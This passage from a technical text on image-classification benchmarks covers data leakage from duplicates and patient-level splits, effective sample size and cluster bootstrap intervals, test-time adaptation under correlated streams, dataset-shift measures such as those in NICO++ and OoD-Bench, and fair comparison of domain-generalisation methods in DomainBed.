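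For the second, they compared one trained network's accuracy on leaked and clean test images, after giving both sets the same mix of families. On MalNet-Tiny's official split, 36.2% of the test images were leaked, and the network's accuracy was 22.0 points higher on them than on the clean images. Leakage would therefore add about 0.362 × 22.0 = 8.0 points to the score, close to the 8.4 points that retraining gave. However, a program with many copies may be a typical member of its family and easy to classify even without leakage. Testing on the same images with and without their copies in training would show whether this explains the difference.

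The size of the drop also depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. On another benchmark, MaleVis, the drop was 3.7 points when Larson and Leach grouped only images with identical perceptual hashes and 7.3 points at their loosest threshold. Papers that report a cleaned score should therefore also report the threshold.

### Splitting by patient, camera or scene

A duplicate search won't pair slices from opposite ends of one person's brain, because they don't look alike, but patient records can. The builder puts all images from the same patient, camera or scene on the same side of the split.

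Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the difference this makes. They trained networks on slices of brain scans to separate patients from healthy people, and divided the data either by slice or by person. They also repeated the experiment after giving each person a random label. The table shows the test accuracy of one of their three networks:

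| Data | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | 66.1% | 97.0% |
| Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | 54.3% | 99.3% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 46.9% | 94.4% |
| Random labels, 200 people | 49.3% | 94.8% |

With random labels there is nothing medical to learn, but the network still scores 94.8% under the slice split. It only has to match a test slice to training slices of the same head and output their label. The score with real Alzheimer's labels is barely higher, at 97.0%, so it is very weak evidence that the network can recognise the disease. With fewer people, the score rose under the slice split and fell under the person split.

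Yagis and colleagues list nine earlier studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment that clearly split their data by slice rather than by person, with accuracies from 90.5% to 99.9%. The practice may still be common. A 2026 review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, found that about 31% of the studies it covered used slices or patches, and that those which fed them to convolutional networks seldom reported splitting by person. The problem also occurs in malaria imaging. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually split a collection of 27,558 blood-cell images at random by cell, although the cells come from only about 200 patient slides and every filename contains the slide's identifier.

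The unit to keep together depends on the claim being tested. If a park will use a classifier at its existing cameras, keeping each burst on one side of the train-test split is enough to prevent the leak. If it will install new cameras, all images from a camera must go on the same side, and the test then also measures distribution shift. For satellite tiles, the unit can be a block of the map, with a strip of unused tiles between training and test blocks.

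A careful builder would do this in order:

1. Choose the unit and find its identifier in the records.
2. Search for near-duplicates across units, because one patient may have two identifiers or two users may upload the same photo. Merge the units that share an image. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together.
3. Assign the merged units to training, validation and test at random.
4. Only then make altered copies of training images or tune any settings. Cropping and flipping before the split would create new duplicates across it.

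An existing benchmark can be cleaned by removing images from either the training set or the test set. Removing them from the training set keeps the test set unchanged but requires retraining every network. Removing them from the test set takes minutes and works for networks already trained, though it can change the class frequencies. After Larson and Leach removed duplicates, the largest class in MaleVis went from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test set.

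### How much a burst is worth

Grouped splitting leaves the second problem, the error bar. Suppose the test set has $n$ images in bursts of $B$, and the classifier's true accuracy is $a$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, within a burst, between being right on one image and being right on another. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{a(1-a)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + \rho(B-1)\bigr)$$

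The first factor is the usual variance for independent images. The second arises because each image shares some of its luck with the $B-1$ others in its burst. Dividing $n$ by this second factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would be equally informative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) recommends using it in place of $n$ in the ordinary formulas:

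$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(B-1)}$$

If a test set has 10,000 images in bursts of 10 with $\rho = 0.5$, the divisor is $1 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5.5$, so the set is equivalent to about 1,800 independent images. At 80% accuracy, the naive 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10{,}000}$, or 0.8 points, but the correct margin is 1.8 points. A one-point lead over a published score would look significant only with the naive margin.

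Longer bursts add little to the effective sample size. With 100 frames in each of the same 1,000 bursts, the test set grows to 100,000 images, but the effective sample size rises only to 1,980. It cannot exceed the number of bursts divided by $\rho$, which is 2,000 here. Filming another 1,000 animals would double the effective sample size.

Since $\rho$ describes the classifier's errors and not the pixels, two classifiers can have different values of $\rho$ on the same images. A quick way to check $\rho$ is to compute the accuracy within each burst and see how much it varies between bursts. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation across bursts of ten images would be 13 points if the images were independent and 30 points if $\rho = 0.5$.

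### The cluster bootstrap

Real groups differ in size, and scores such as macro F1 have no simple variance formula. The cluster bootstrap handles both problems by resampling whole groups, as described earlier for test sites. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) applies it to patients, using 2,000 resamples. Each resample includes all of a patient's images every time that patient is drawn. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores.

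Resampling images rather than patients would treat a patient's ten images as if they came from ten patients, making the confidence interval too narrow. One can compare two classifiers by scoring both on each resample and taking the interval of the difference between their scores.

Sometimes the identifiers are missing. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) studies outlining structures in medical images. Some of its 681 colonoscopy images were frames from the same video, so the paper used the images alone to sort them into 273 video sequences, averaging about 2.5 images each. It then resampled the sequences to check its ordinary intervals. If the sequences were equally long, even perfect correlation within them would make the intervals only about 1.6 times as wide, so dependence matters less there than in the bursts above.

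With very few groups, the cluster bootstrap interval is too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes a correction that uses the $t$ distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With ten patients, this widens the interval by 15%. No interval corrects for leakage. If test patients also appear in training, the score is inflated, and the cluster bootstrap only measures the uncertainty around that inflated score.

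### When the order of the test images matters

An ordinary network makes the same prediction for an image regardless of which images came before it. Some newer methods adjust the network during testing, using each batch of unlabelled images as it arrives, so dependence between successive test images can change the network's predictions.

Many such methods work through batch normalisation. A layer of this type rescales each feature $f$ with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

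$$\gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the training images. Adaptation methods recalculate them from the current test batch, so that a change common to all its images, such as fog, cancels out.

Suppose a feature equals 2 for cows and 0 for camels, with an average of 1 in training. After subtracting the average, cows have +1 and camels −1, and the next layer separates them at 0. Fog now adds 1 to every image. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

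| Foggy photo | Feature | Minus training average | Minus average of a mixed batch | Minus average of a one-class batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Camel | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A mixed batch has an average of 2, and subtracting it restores the original values. In a batch of only cows, the average is 3, so subtracting it removes the evidence for "cow" along with the fog. A batch of only camels ends up with the same value, so the network can no longer distinguish cows from camels.

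Some methods also train the network to be more confident on each batch. If a batch contains mostly one class, this can push the network towards predicting that class for later images too.

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured how the order of images affects error on CIFAR10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images. On a shuffled stream, the best earlier method had an error of 17.8%. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, a different earlier method was best, with an error of about 36%. Their own method had errors of 17.6% and 21.1% on the two streams. It keeps the training averages unless an image's own average differs by more than chance would explain, and it adapts on a memory of 64 images chosen to balance the predicted classes. The comparison is not entirely even, because they built their modified normalisation layers into the network before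 training it.

Averaging the statistics over earlier batches also brings in more classes. However, *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) notes that the further back the average reaches, the less precisely it describes the current batch. For example, if fog has just lifted, statistics from the foggy batches describe the new images poorly.

CLIP's usual image networks have no batch normalisation, and methods that adapt CLIP seem to fail less badly. Huang and colleagues tested several on streams with increasingly strong class correlation. Most performed close to unadapted CLIP, though they got worse as the correlation grew. Two methods designed for correlated streams improved instead, and one reached 71.0% when the classes arrived one after another. That method gains its advantage by relying on neighbouring images probably sharing a class, so the advantage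 should shrink on a shuffled stream.

The order of the images is therefore part of the benchmark for any method that adapts during testing. Researchers often generate correlated streams with a Dirichlet distribution, as in the federated splits, and a method may score unusually well or badly on a single stream by chance. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages results over 100 streams per setting. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports results for two stream orders with images arriving one at a time, which also shows whether a method needs a large batch to work at all.

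## Measuring how far test images lie from training images

A duplicate search compares two images at a time. Most researchers judge how far a whole test set differs from the training set by the drop in accuracy, but the drop depends on the model as well as the data. When the cow and camel proportions reverse, the background classifier loses 80 points and the shape classifier loses none, although both are tested on the same photos. A small drop can therefore result from a robust model or a mild shift.

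A measure that doesn't depend on the classifier under test would help tell these apart, and benchmark builders could use it to set the size of a shift in advance. NICO's Non-I.I.D. Index was one attempt, but it combines every kind of change into a single number, while two later proposals each use two numbers.

### NICO++

The first proposal came with NICO++, the larger successor to NICO that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. NICO++ has 80 classes, half of them animals and the rest plants, vehicles and other objects. Unlike in NICO, every class appears in the same ten common domains: water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each class also has ten domains of its own, such as an action, a colour or a camera angle.

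Zhang and colleagues searched for more than 32,000 phrases, such as "dog sitting on grass", and downloaded over a million images. Two annotators labelled the class and domain of each image, and the image was kept only if they agreed. This left 232,400 images, less than a quarter of those downloaded. The rule removes wrong labels but probably also many photos that are hard to label.

The common domains still overlap, since a cow on grass is usually outdoors. One of the official splits tests on "outdoor" and "water" and trains on "grass" and three others, so its training images will include plenty of outdoor scenes. Only six of the ten common domains were public when the paper appeared, and the official splits use those six.

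### Two measures and two bounds

Let $L_D(h_1,h_2)$ be the average loss between two classifiers on images from distribution $D$. With errors as the loss, this is the share of images on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues measure covariate shift by the discrepancy distance, an existing quantity from learning theory:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2 \in H} \left| L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2) - L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2) \right|$$

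One measure of the distance between training and test images uses pairs of classifiers from a set $H$. It is the largest difference, over all such pairs, between how often the two classifiers disagree on training images and how often they disagree on test images. If $H$ contains every possible classifier, this distance equals half the total difference between the training and test densities, $\frac{1}{2}\int |p_{\text{tr}}(x)-p_{\text{te}}(x)|\,dx$. It also equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the best possible accuracy at telling training images from test images, given equal numbers of both.

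For concept shift, let $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ be the correct labelling rules in training and testing. The measure is the share of images on which the rules differ. Counting on training images and on test images can give different answers, so Zhang and colleagues keep both, as $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$ and $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$. If a classifier $h$ has training error $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ and test error $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$, then

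$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{te}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{tr}} + M_{\text{cov}} + M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$$

The proof of the upper bound has two steps. First, measuring the loss between $h$ and the test rule on training images instead of test images changes it by at most $M_{\text{cov}}$. Second, replacing the test rule with the training rule adds at most the loss between the two rules. The second step requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which is true of the error rate but not of cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

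With reversed proportions, the share of each of the four groups of cows and camels changes by 0.4, so the covariate shift is half of 1.6, or 0.8. The photos are clear, so the concept shift is 0. The background classifier has a training error of 0.1, so the upper bound on its test error is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9. Its actual test error is also 0.9, so no tighter bound could hold in general.

If the animals appear only as smudges, the mix of images stays the same and only the class probabilities change, by 0.8. The loss used in the table is the difference in class probabilities.

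| | Clear photos | Only the background legible |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.8 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 0 | 0.8 |
| Upper bound on test error, if training error is 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lower bound on test error, if training error is 0.1 | None (−0.9) | 0.7 |

The upper bound is the same in both cases, but the lower bound is informative only for the smudges, where every classifier that does well in training has to fail.

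### What the measured values mean

Zhang and colleagues estimated these quantities for several domain generalisation benchmarks. PACS shows seven classes in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home (65 classes) and DomainNet (345 classes) also mix photos with drawings, while VLCS combines photos of five classes from four datasets.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (min) | Concept shift (max) | Max concept shift minus covariate shift |
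|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.212 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.310 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.267 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.267 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | −0.146 |

The NICO++ paper argues that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes it demanding, and a small concept shift, which makes it solvable. According to the lower bound, a positive number in the last column is a loss that no training method can avoid. On PACS, a model with no training errors could score at most 78.8%. Only NICO++ has a negative value in that column.

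The argument about concept shift is sound in principle, and the same objection applies to a benchmark made of smudges. But the values in the table are hard to believe as measurements of concept shift. A value of 0.537 would mean that the labelling rules for two sets of PACS domains disagree on more than half of the pictures, yet a sketch of a dog is labelled "dog", just as a photo is.

The likely explanation is the estimation method. Nobody can observe the labelling rules directly, so Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the source domains and another on the target domains, and ran both on both sets of images. If the target model fits the target images well, its disagreement with the source model on those images is roughly the source model's test error. The "concept shift" is then largely each model's failure to generalise to the other's domains. On NICO++ the larger value is 0.192,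 close to the 23% average error of ERM on unseen domains in their experiments.

In the toy example, ERM learns "grass means cow" from the training photos and "grass means camel" from the reversed ones. The two models disagree on every photo, so the estimated concept shift is 1, when the true value is 0. With a covariate shift of 0.8, the lower bound would then imply that every classifier without training errors has a test error of at least 20%, although one that recognises the animals perfectly would have none.

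The covariate shift may instead be underestimated, because Zhang and colleagues measure it by training two networks jointly to agree on one set and disagree on the other, and training may stop well short of the best possible pair. With errors as the loss, the value of 0.325 for PACS corresponds to telling source from target images with 66% accuracy. That accuracy seems far too low for sets that differ in drawing style, given that Liu and He's network could name the source of ordinary web photos 84.7% of the time. We therefore can't conclude much from the similar values for PACS and NICO++, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that backgrounds can shift images as strongly as styles do.

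Overestimating concept shift and underestimating covariate shift both raise the values in the last column, so the ceilings they imply are probably too low. ERM reached 81.5% on PACS in another group's tests, but that alone does not refute a ceiling of 78.8%, because the splits differ and each estimate has an error range of about 0.05.

A large covariate shift also raises the ceiling only by loosening the bound. As the shift approaches 1, neither the upper nor the lower bound rules out any test error. The negative value for NICO++ therefore means only that the bound does not rule out a perfect score, not that one is attainable. The low cross-domain error is more useful evidence. It suggests that NICO++ photos of a class look alike across domains, though it could equally mean that the benchmark is easier.

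### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, start from the assumption that the labelling rule never changes. They also assume equal class frequencies, which a builder can arrange by reweighting. What remains are the features that don't determine the label, such as background or style. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of these features $z$. Ye and colleagues divide the values of $z$ into a set $S$ that occurs in only one of the two distributions and a set $T$ that occurs in both:

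$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift measures new contexts, and correlation shift measures changed links between contexts and classes. Both lie between 0 and 1.

In the reversed test set, grass and sand are as common as before, so the diversity shift is 0. The probability of "cow" given grass falls from 0.9 to 0.1, giving a correlation shift of 0.8. Under the discrepancy distance, the same 0.8 was classed as covariate shift because that distance is computed on the whole photo, including the animal, which determines the label. The two classifications are compatible, but readers comparing a paper on "covariate shift" with one on "correlation shift" should check which features each term refers to.

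Diversity shift has an awkward jump. Suppose a share $s$ of the test photos show snow, which is absent from the training set, and the rest show grass or sand. The value is $s/2$, so it reaches 0.495 at 99% snow. At 100%, it jumps to 1 because grass and sand are now missing from the test set and also belong to $S$.

To estimate both numbers, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which set an image came from, given the image and its class. They reduce each image to eight of this network's features, fit smooth densities to those features, and approximate the integrals by random sampling.

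| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita, four cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |

It is plausible that held-out cameras, hospitals and styles generally produce diversity shift and that planted correlations generally produce correlation shift. Ye and colleagues tested 15 alternatives to ERM, and none ranked above ERM on both kinds of dataset, so the distinction also seems to matter for training methods. Dimitriadis and colleagues built test sets with diversity shift alone by cutting connected regions out of their training data.

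The individual numbers are much less dependable. The value for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum and has an error range of ±0.80. ImageNet-R differs from ImageNet mainly in style, yet its diversity shift is 0.06, compared with 0.81 for PACS. ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, so some of its apparent correlation shift may be sampling noise.

Three of the datasets come with group sizes, so we can apply the definition directly to the labelled nuisance and compare:

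| Split used by Ye and colleagues | Correlation shift from the group labels | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NICO, animals or vehicles in four contexts | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| CelebA, hair colour and gender | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Measured from its labels, NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three datasets, but its estimated shift is the smallest. The network's eight features probably capture red and green far better than "in forest" or "on beach". Such estimates can follow the trend within one dataset, as they did when Ye and colleagues varied the colours of Colored MNIST, and still rank different datasets in the wrong order. The 0.86 is also specific to their split of NICO, which places about 96% of the animals in forest or on grass in training. Another split would have a different value.

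Zhang and colleagues object that the method requires separating the features that determine the label from the rest, which may be impossible. They also point out that labelling rules can differ between domains. Both points are fair, but their own estimate of concept shift does not solve the second problem.

### Reporting a shift

When images have context labels, the simplest measure doesn't require a neural network. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) assumes a test set with groups of equal size and describes the training set with three numbers: the share of images whose context and class agree, the imbalance of the classes, and the imbalance of the contexts. A value of 0.5 means no shift. The toy collection scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. These numbers are exact, but they only cover labelled attributes.

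| Measure | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shares from context labels | The exact change in the labelled contexts | That nothing else changed |
| Non-I.I.D. Index | That average features within a class moved by more than chance | The kind of shift, or a change in spread |
| Discrepancy distance, on held-out images | That the two sets differ at least this much | That they are similar, if the value is low |
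| Error of models across domains | That these models transfer badly | That the labelling rule changed |
| Diversity and correlation shift | Which kind dominates, if the estimate passes a check | A reliable ranking of datasets |

None of these measures reliably indicates how hard the test images are to classify. A change in image compression could make two sets of images perfectly distinguishable without harming any classifier's performance, and Ye and colleagues warn against reading their values as difficulty. *ODP-Bench* (2025) assembles 29 datasets for the separate task of predicting a given model's accuracy under shift.

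A builder can still get useful numbers from these measures by working in this order:

1. Compute the group shares from the labels, for training and test images.
2. Choose one feature extractor and keep it for every split. Publish its weights, the layer and the number of features, so that others can compute comparable values.
3. Make a baseline from random splits with the same number of images per class as the real one. Repeat it perhaps twenty times and report the range. Zhang and colleagues list 0 for i.i.d. data with no error range, which is probably the theoretical value and not an estimate.
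4. Check the measure on a shift of known size. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) puts a coloured square in every training image and varies how often its colour matches the class. For new content, it trains on some kinds of flower and tests on others. A measure that doesn't rise with such changes will not detect subtler ones.
5. Train a classifier to tell training images from test images and score it on held-out images, once overall and once within each class. In the toy example, the background alone gives 50% accuracy overall but 90% among cows, which points to a changed correlation. On 2,000 held-out images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of 2.2 points, so $2a-1$ has a margin of about 0.04.
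6. Report the error of models across domains under that name. To measure concept shift, ask the annotators of each domain to label a sample of the other domain's images and count how often they disagree with the recorded labels, compared with how often they disagree on their own.

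## Comparing training methods fairly

Most papers that use these benchmarks argue that a new training method handles a shift better than ERM. The claimed gain is often a point or two. The choice of network or the way of picking the final model can change a score by more than that, so a fair comparison keeps everything except the training method the same.

### The usual procedure

Papers on domain generalisation usually report results on five datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and a four-camera version of Terra Incognita. Researchers hold out one domain at a time for testing. For PACS, they train on photos, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. They repeat this with each of the other three styles held out, then average the four accuracies.

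Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and trying more combinations of them gives a method an advantage. Researchers should therefore try the same number of combinations for each method. They should choose among them without labelled images from the held-out domain, which a real user would not have, and repeat the whole process with new random seeds.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, followed this procedure on a large scale. They used their software, DomainBed, to compare ERM with eight other methods on the five datasets above, plus Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits. For each method and held-out domain, they drew 20 settings at random. They set aside 20% of each domain's images for choosing among the 20 models, and ran the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and splits,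 training 45,900 networks in total.

For all but the two digit datasets, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. The table shows average accuracy on held-out domains when they chose models by accuracy on images from the training domains:

| Dataset | Domains | ERM | Range of the other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | 85.7% | 82.8% to 86.0% |
| VLCS | 4 | 77.4% | 76.7% to 78.7% |
| Office-Home | 4 | 67.5% | 65.4% to 69.0% |
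| Terra Incognita | 4 | 47.2% | 46.1% to 49.3% |
| DomainNet | 6 | 41.2% | 33.7% to 41.8% |

Across all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0%. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst, group DRO with domains as its groups, averaged 65.5%.

ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find, including by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home. This second comparison is less fair, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that the older methods might also improve with a larger network and better tuning. Even the comparison inside DomainBed may slightly favour ERM, because it has fewer settings than most of its rivals and 20 random draws therefore cover them more thoroughly.

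### Choosing the model

DomainBed has three rules for choosing among the 20 models. The first is accuracy on images held out from the training domains. The second is cross-validation, which leaves out each training domain in turn, measures accuracy on it, and then retrains on all of them with the settings that did best on average. The third is accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule "oracle" selection, but unlike with the oracles in earlier sections, the model trains only on the other domains. They include it for comparison but don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

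| Rule for choosing the model | ERM, seven datasets | CORAL, seven | IRM, seven | ERM, five usual datasets | CORAL, five | IRM, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% | 62.5% |
| Leaving out training domains | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 63.2% |

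Suppose researchers chose their IRM model using the test domain and copied ERM's score from a study that used the first rule. IRM would appear to win by 2.2 points (69.2% against 67.0%). If both methods used the first rule, IRM would lose by 1.0 point.

Nearly all of IRM's rise comes from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy went from 51.8% when models were selected on validation images from the training domains to 70.2% when they were selected on labelled test images. Colour is a better cue than shape in the training domains, so the first rule favours models that rely on colour, and all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% under it. Selecting on test images favours models that rely on shape, which IRM produces with some settings. On the five usual datasets, IRM is less accurate than ERM under every selection rule.

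Using test labels to choose a model can also make a large difference on photographs. On Terra Incognita, it raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, a larger change than the 3.2-point gap between the best and worst of the nine methods under the first rule. The gain comes from knowing which settings suit the new camera, which requires labelling some of its photos. It is not simply luck on the scored photos, because DomainBed uses different images to choose the model.

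### Four alternatives to ordinary training

**CORAL** adds a penalty when the network's features have different statistics in different training domains. Let $\mu_i$ be the average feature vector in domain $i$ and $C_i$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Up to constants that differ between implementations, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ERM}} + \gamma \sum_{i<j} \left( \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \|C_i - C_j\|_F^2 \right)$$

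where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and the last term adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. The penalty should discourage features that represent the drawing style or the camera. But if one camera sees mostly bobcats and another mostly coyotes, even perfect features for recognising animals will have different averages, and CORAL penalises them too. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, show the cost of too strong a penalty on coloured and rotated digits. With 17 training domains, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 500 lowered CORAL's accuracy from 69.4% to 59.8%.

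**SWAD** leaves the training loss alone and averages the network's weights over many training steps. It tracks the loss on validation images from the training domains, starts averaging when that loss stops falling, and stops when it begins to rise. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, the final network has weights

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e}\theta_t$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the first and last steps of this stretch. The weights keep moving from step to step even when the loss is almost flat, and averaging cancels some of that movement. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

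EoA, short for Ensemble of Averages, averages weights during training in several independent runs, then combines the predictions of the resulting networks. Classifying a photo therefore takes several times as much computation as using one network. A lead over one ERM network could come partly from having more networks, so a fairer baseline would be an ensemble of the same number of ERM networks.

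**MixStyle** changes the features of training images inside the network. It treats the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature map as a description of the image's style, much as AdaIN does in Stylized Meta-Album. For an image with features $f$, it picks a second image with features $f'$, draws a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and replaces $f$ with

$$\bigl(\lambda\sigma(f)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(f')\bigr)\,\frac{f-\mu(f)}{\sigma(f)} + \lambda\mu(f)+(1-\lambda)\mu(f')$$

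The label stays the same, so the network learns to recognise the first image's content in a blend of two styles. This may help it handle styles it has not seen.

### Results on NICO++

Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with 19 other methods on the six public domains of NICO++. They trained a ResNet-50 on four domains and tested it on the other two, and did this three times so that every domain was a test domain once. They trained their oracle on other images from the test domains.

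| Method | Accuracy on held-out domains | Share of the gap between ERM and the oracle closed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.08% | 0% |
| MixStyle | 70.66% | Below ERM |
| CORAL | 78.38% | 11% |
| SWAD | 78.65% | 13% |
| EoA | 78.88% | 15% |
| Oracle | 88.99% | 100% |

Of the 19 methods, EoA scored highest, and 16 beat ERM. CORAL, SWAD and EoA each beat ERM in all six test domains, so their gains are consistent, though small. EoA scored 0.23 points higher than SWAD, which needs only one network.

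MixStyle's poor result on NICO++ can't be due only to the domains there differing in content more than in style. On Office-Home, where the domains do differ in style, Nguyen and colleagues list MixStyle at 59.8% and ERM at 66.6%.

The ranking also depends on how the contexts relate to the classes. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each class its own dominant contexts. In one version, a context could appear with one class in training and another in testing, which creates spurious correlations. StableNet, the successor to CNBB, scored 77.37% in this version and ERM 74.19%, so StableNet closed about 31% of the gap to the oracle. The two methods were only 0.18 points apart in another version, which kept the dominant contexts out of the test set, so StableNet gained most where there were harmful correlations to remove.

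### How much scores vary between runs

Zhang and colleagues also trained each method with three random seeds and measured the spread of its test accuracy, both between seeds and over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data) of a run. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points:

| Method | PACS, epochs | PACS, seeds | NICO++, epochs | NICO++, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
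| ERM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| CORAL | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| SWAD | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| EoA | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| MixStyle | 1.53 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

If two methods' accuracy varies between runs as much as ERM's, and each method is run three times, the 95% margin for the difference between their averages is about 1.9 points on PACS and 0.2 on NICO++. CORAL's 0.3-point lead over ERM on PACS in DomainBed is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but its 1.3-point lead on NICO++ is well outside the margin.

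The spread between seeds was smaller on NICO++ than on PACS for all 16 methods in this test, although three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low concept shift of NICO++. The dataset's size probably also helps, because each image counts for less in a larger test set. The smaller spread leaves less to gain from choosing models on the test domain. Zhang and colleagues put that gain for ERM at 2.66 points on PACS and 0.39 on NICO++.

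### Different baselines, different conclusions

The ERM score itself changes from paper to paper. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, propose CPCNet, which encourages the features of all training domains to vary along the same directions. They reran the older methods themselves under one protocol. Here are their scores beside those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, all with a ResNet-50:

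| Dataset | ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | ERM, Chen and Seghouane | CPCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| Average | 69.5% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

CPCNet beats Chen and Seghouane's own run of ERM by 0.8 points on average, but ties with DomainBed's ERM. On Terra Incognita, it looks slightly better than DomainBed's ERM but is 1.6 points worse than the rerun. Rerunning ERM was the right decision, because it holds the code and training schedule constant. But DomainBed searched over 20 settings for ERM, while Chen and Seghouane fixed the training settings and searched only over two settings specific to CPCNet. A gain over an ERM that scores below its published level may therefore shrink once the baseline is tuned.

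### Changing the network

Papers often introduce a new method together with a newer backbone, the pretrained network it builds on. Nguyen and colleagues report results for ERM with a ResNet-50 and with DeiT-S/16, a small transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Switching to the transformer raised average accuracy on four datasets from 59.8% to 61.9%. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on Office-Home and 5.7 on DomainNet but fell from 47.2% to 42.0% on Terra Incognita. The same change of backbone could therefore look good or bad depending on which datasets a paper uses.

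Their own method, MESSI, adds several small sub-networks ("experts") to the transformer and aligns the features of only those domains that use the same expert. Their controls on PACS let us divide its lead over the ResNet-50 into parts:

| Model | PACS | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ERM | 83.8% | |
| DeiT-S/16 with ERM | 86.2% | 2.4 points |
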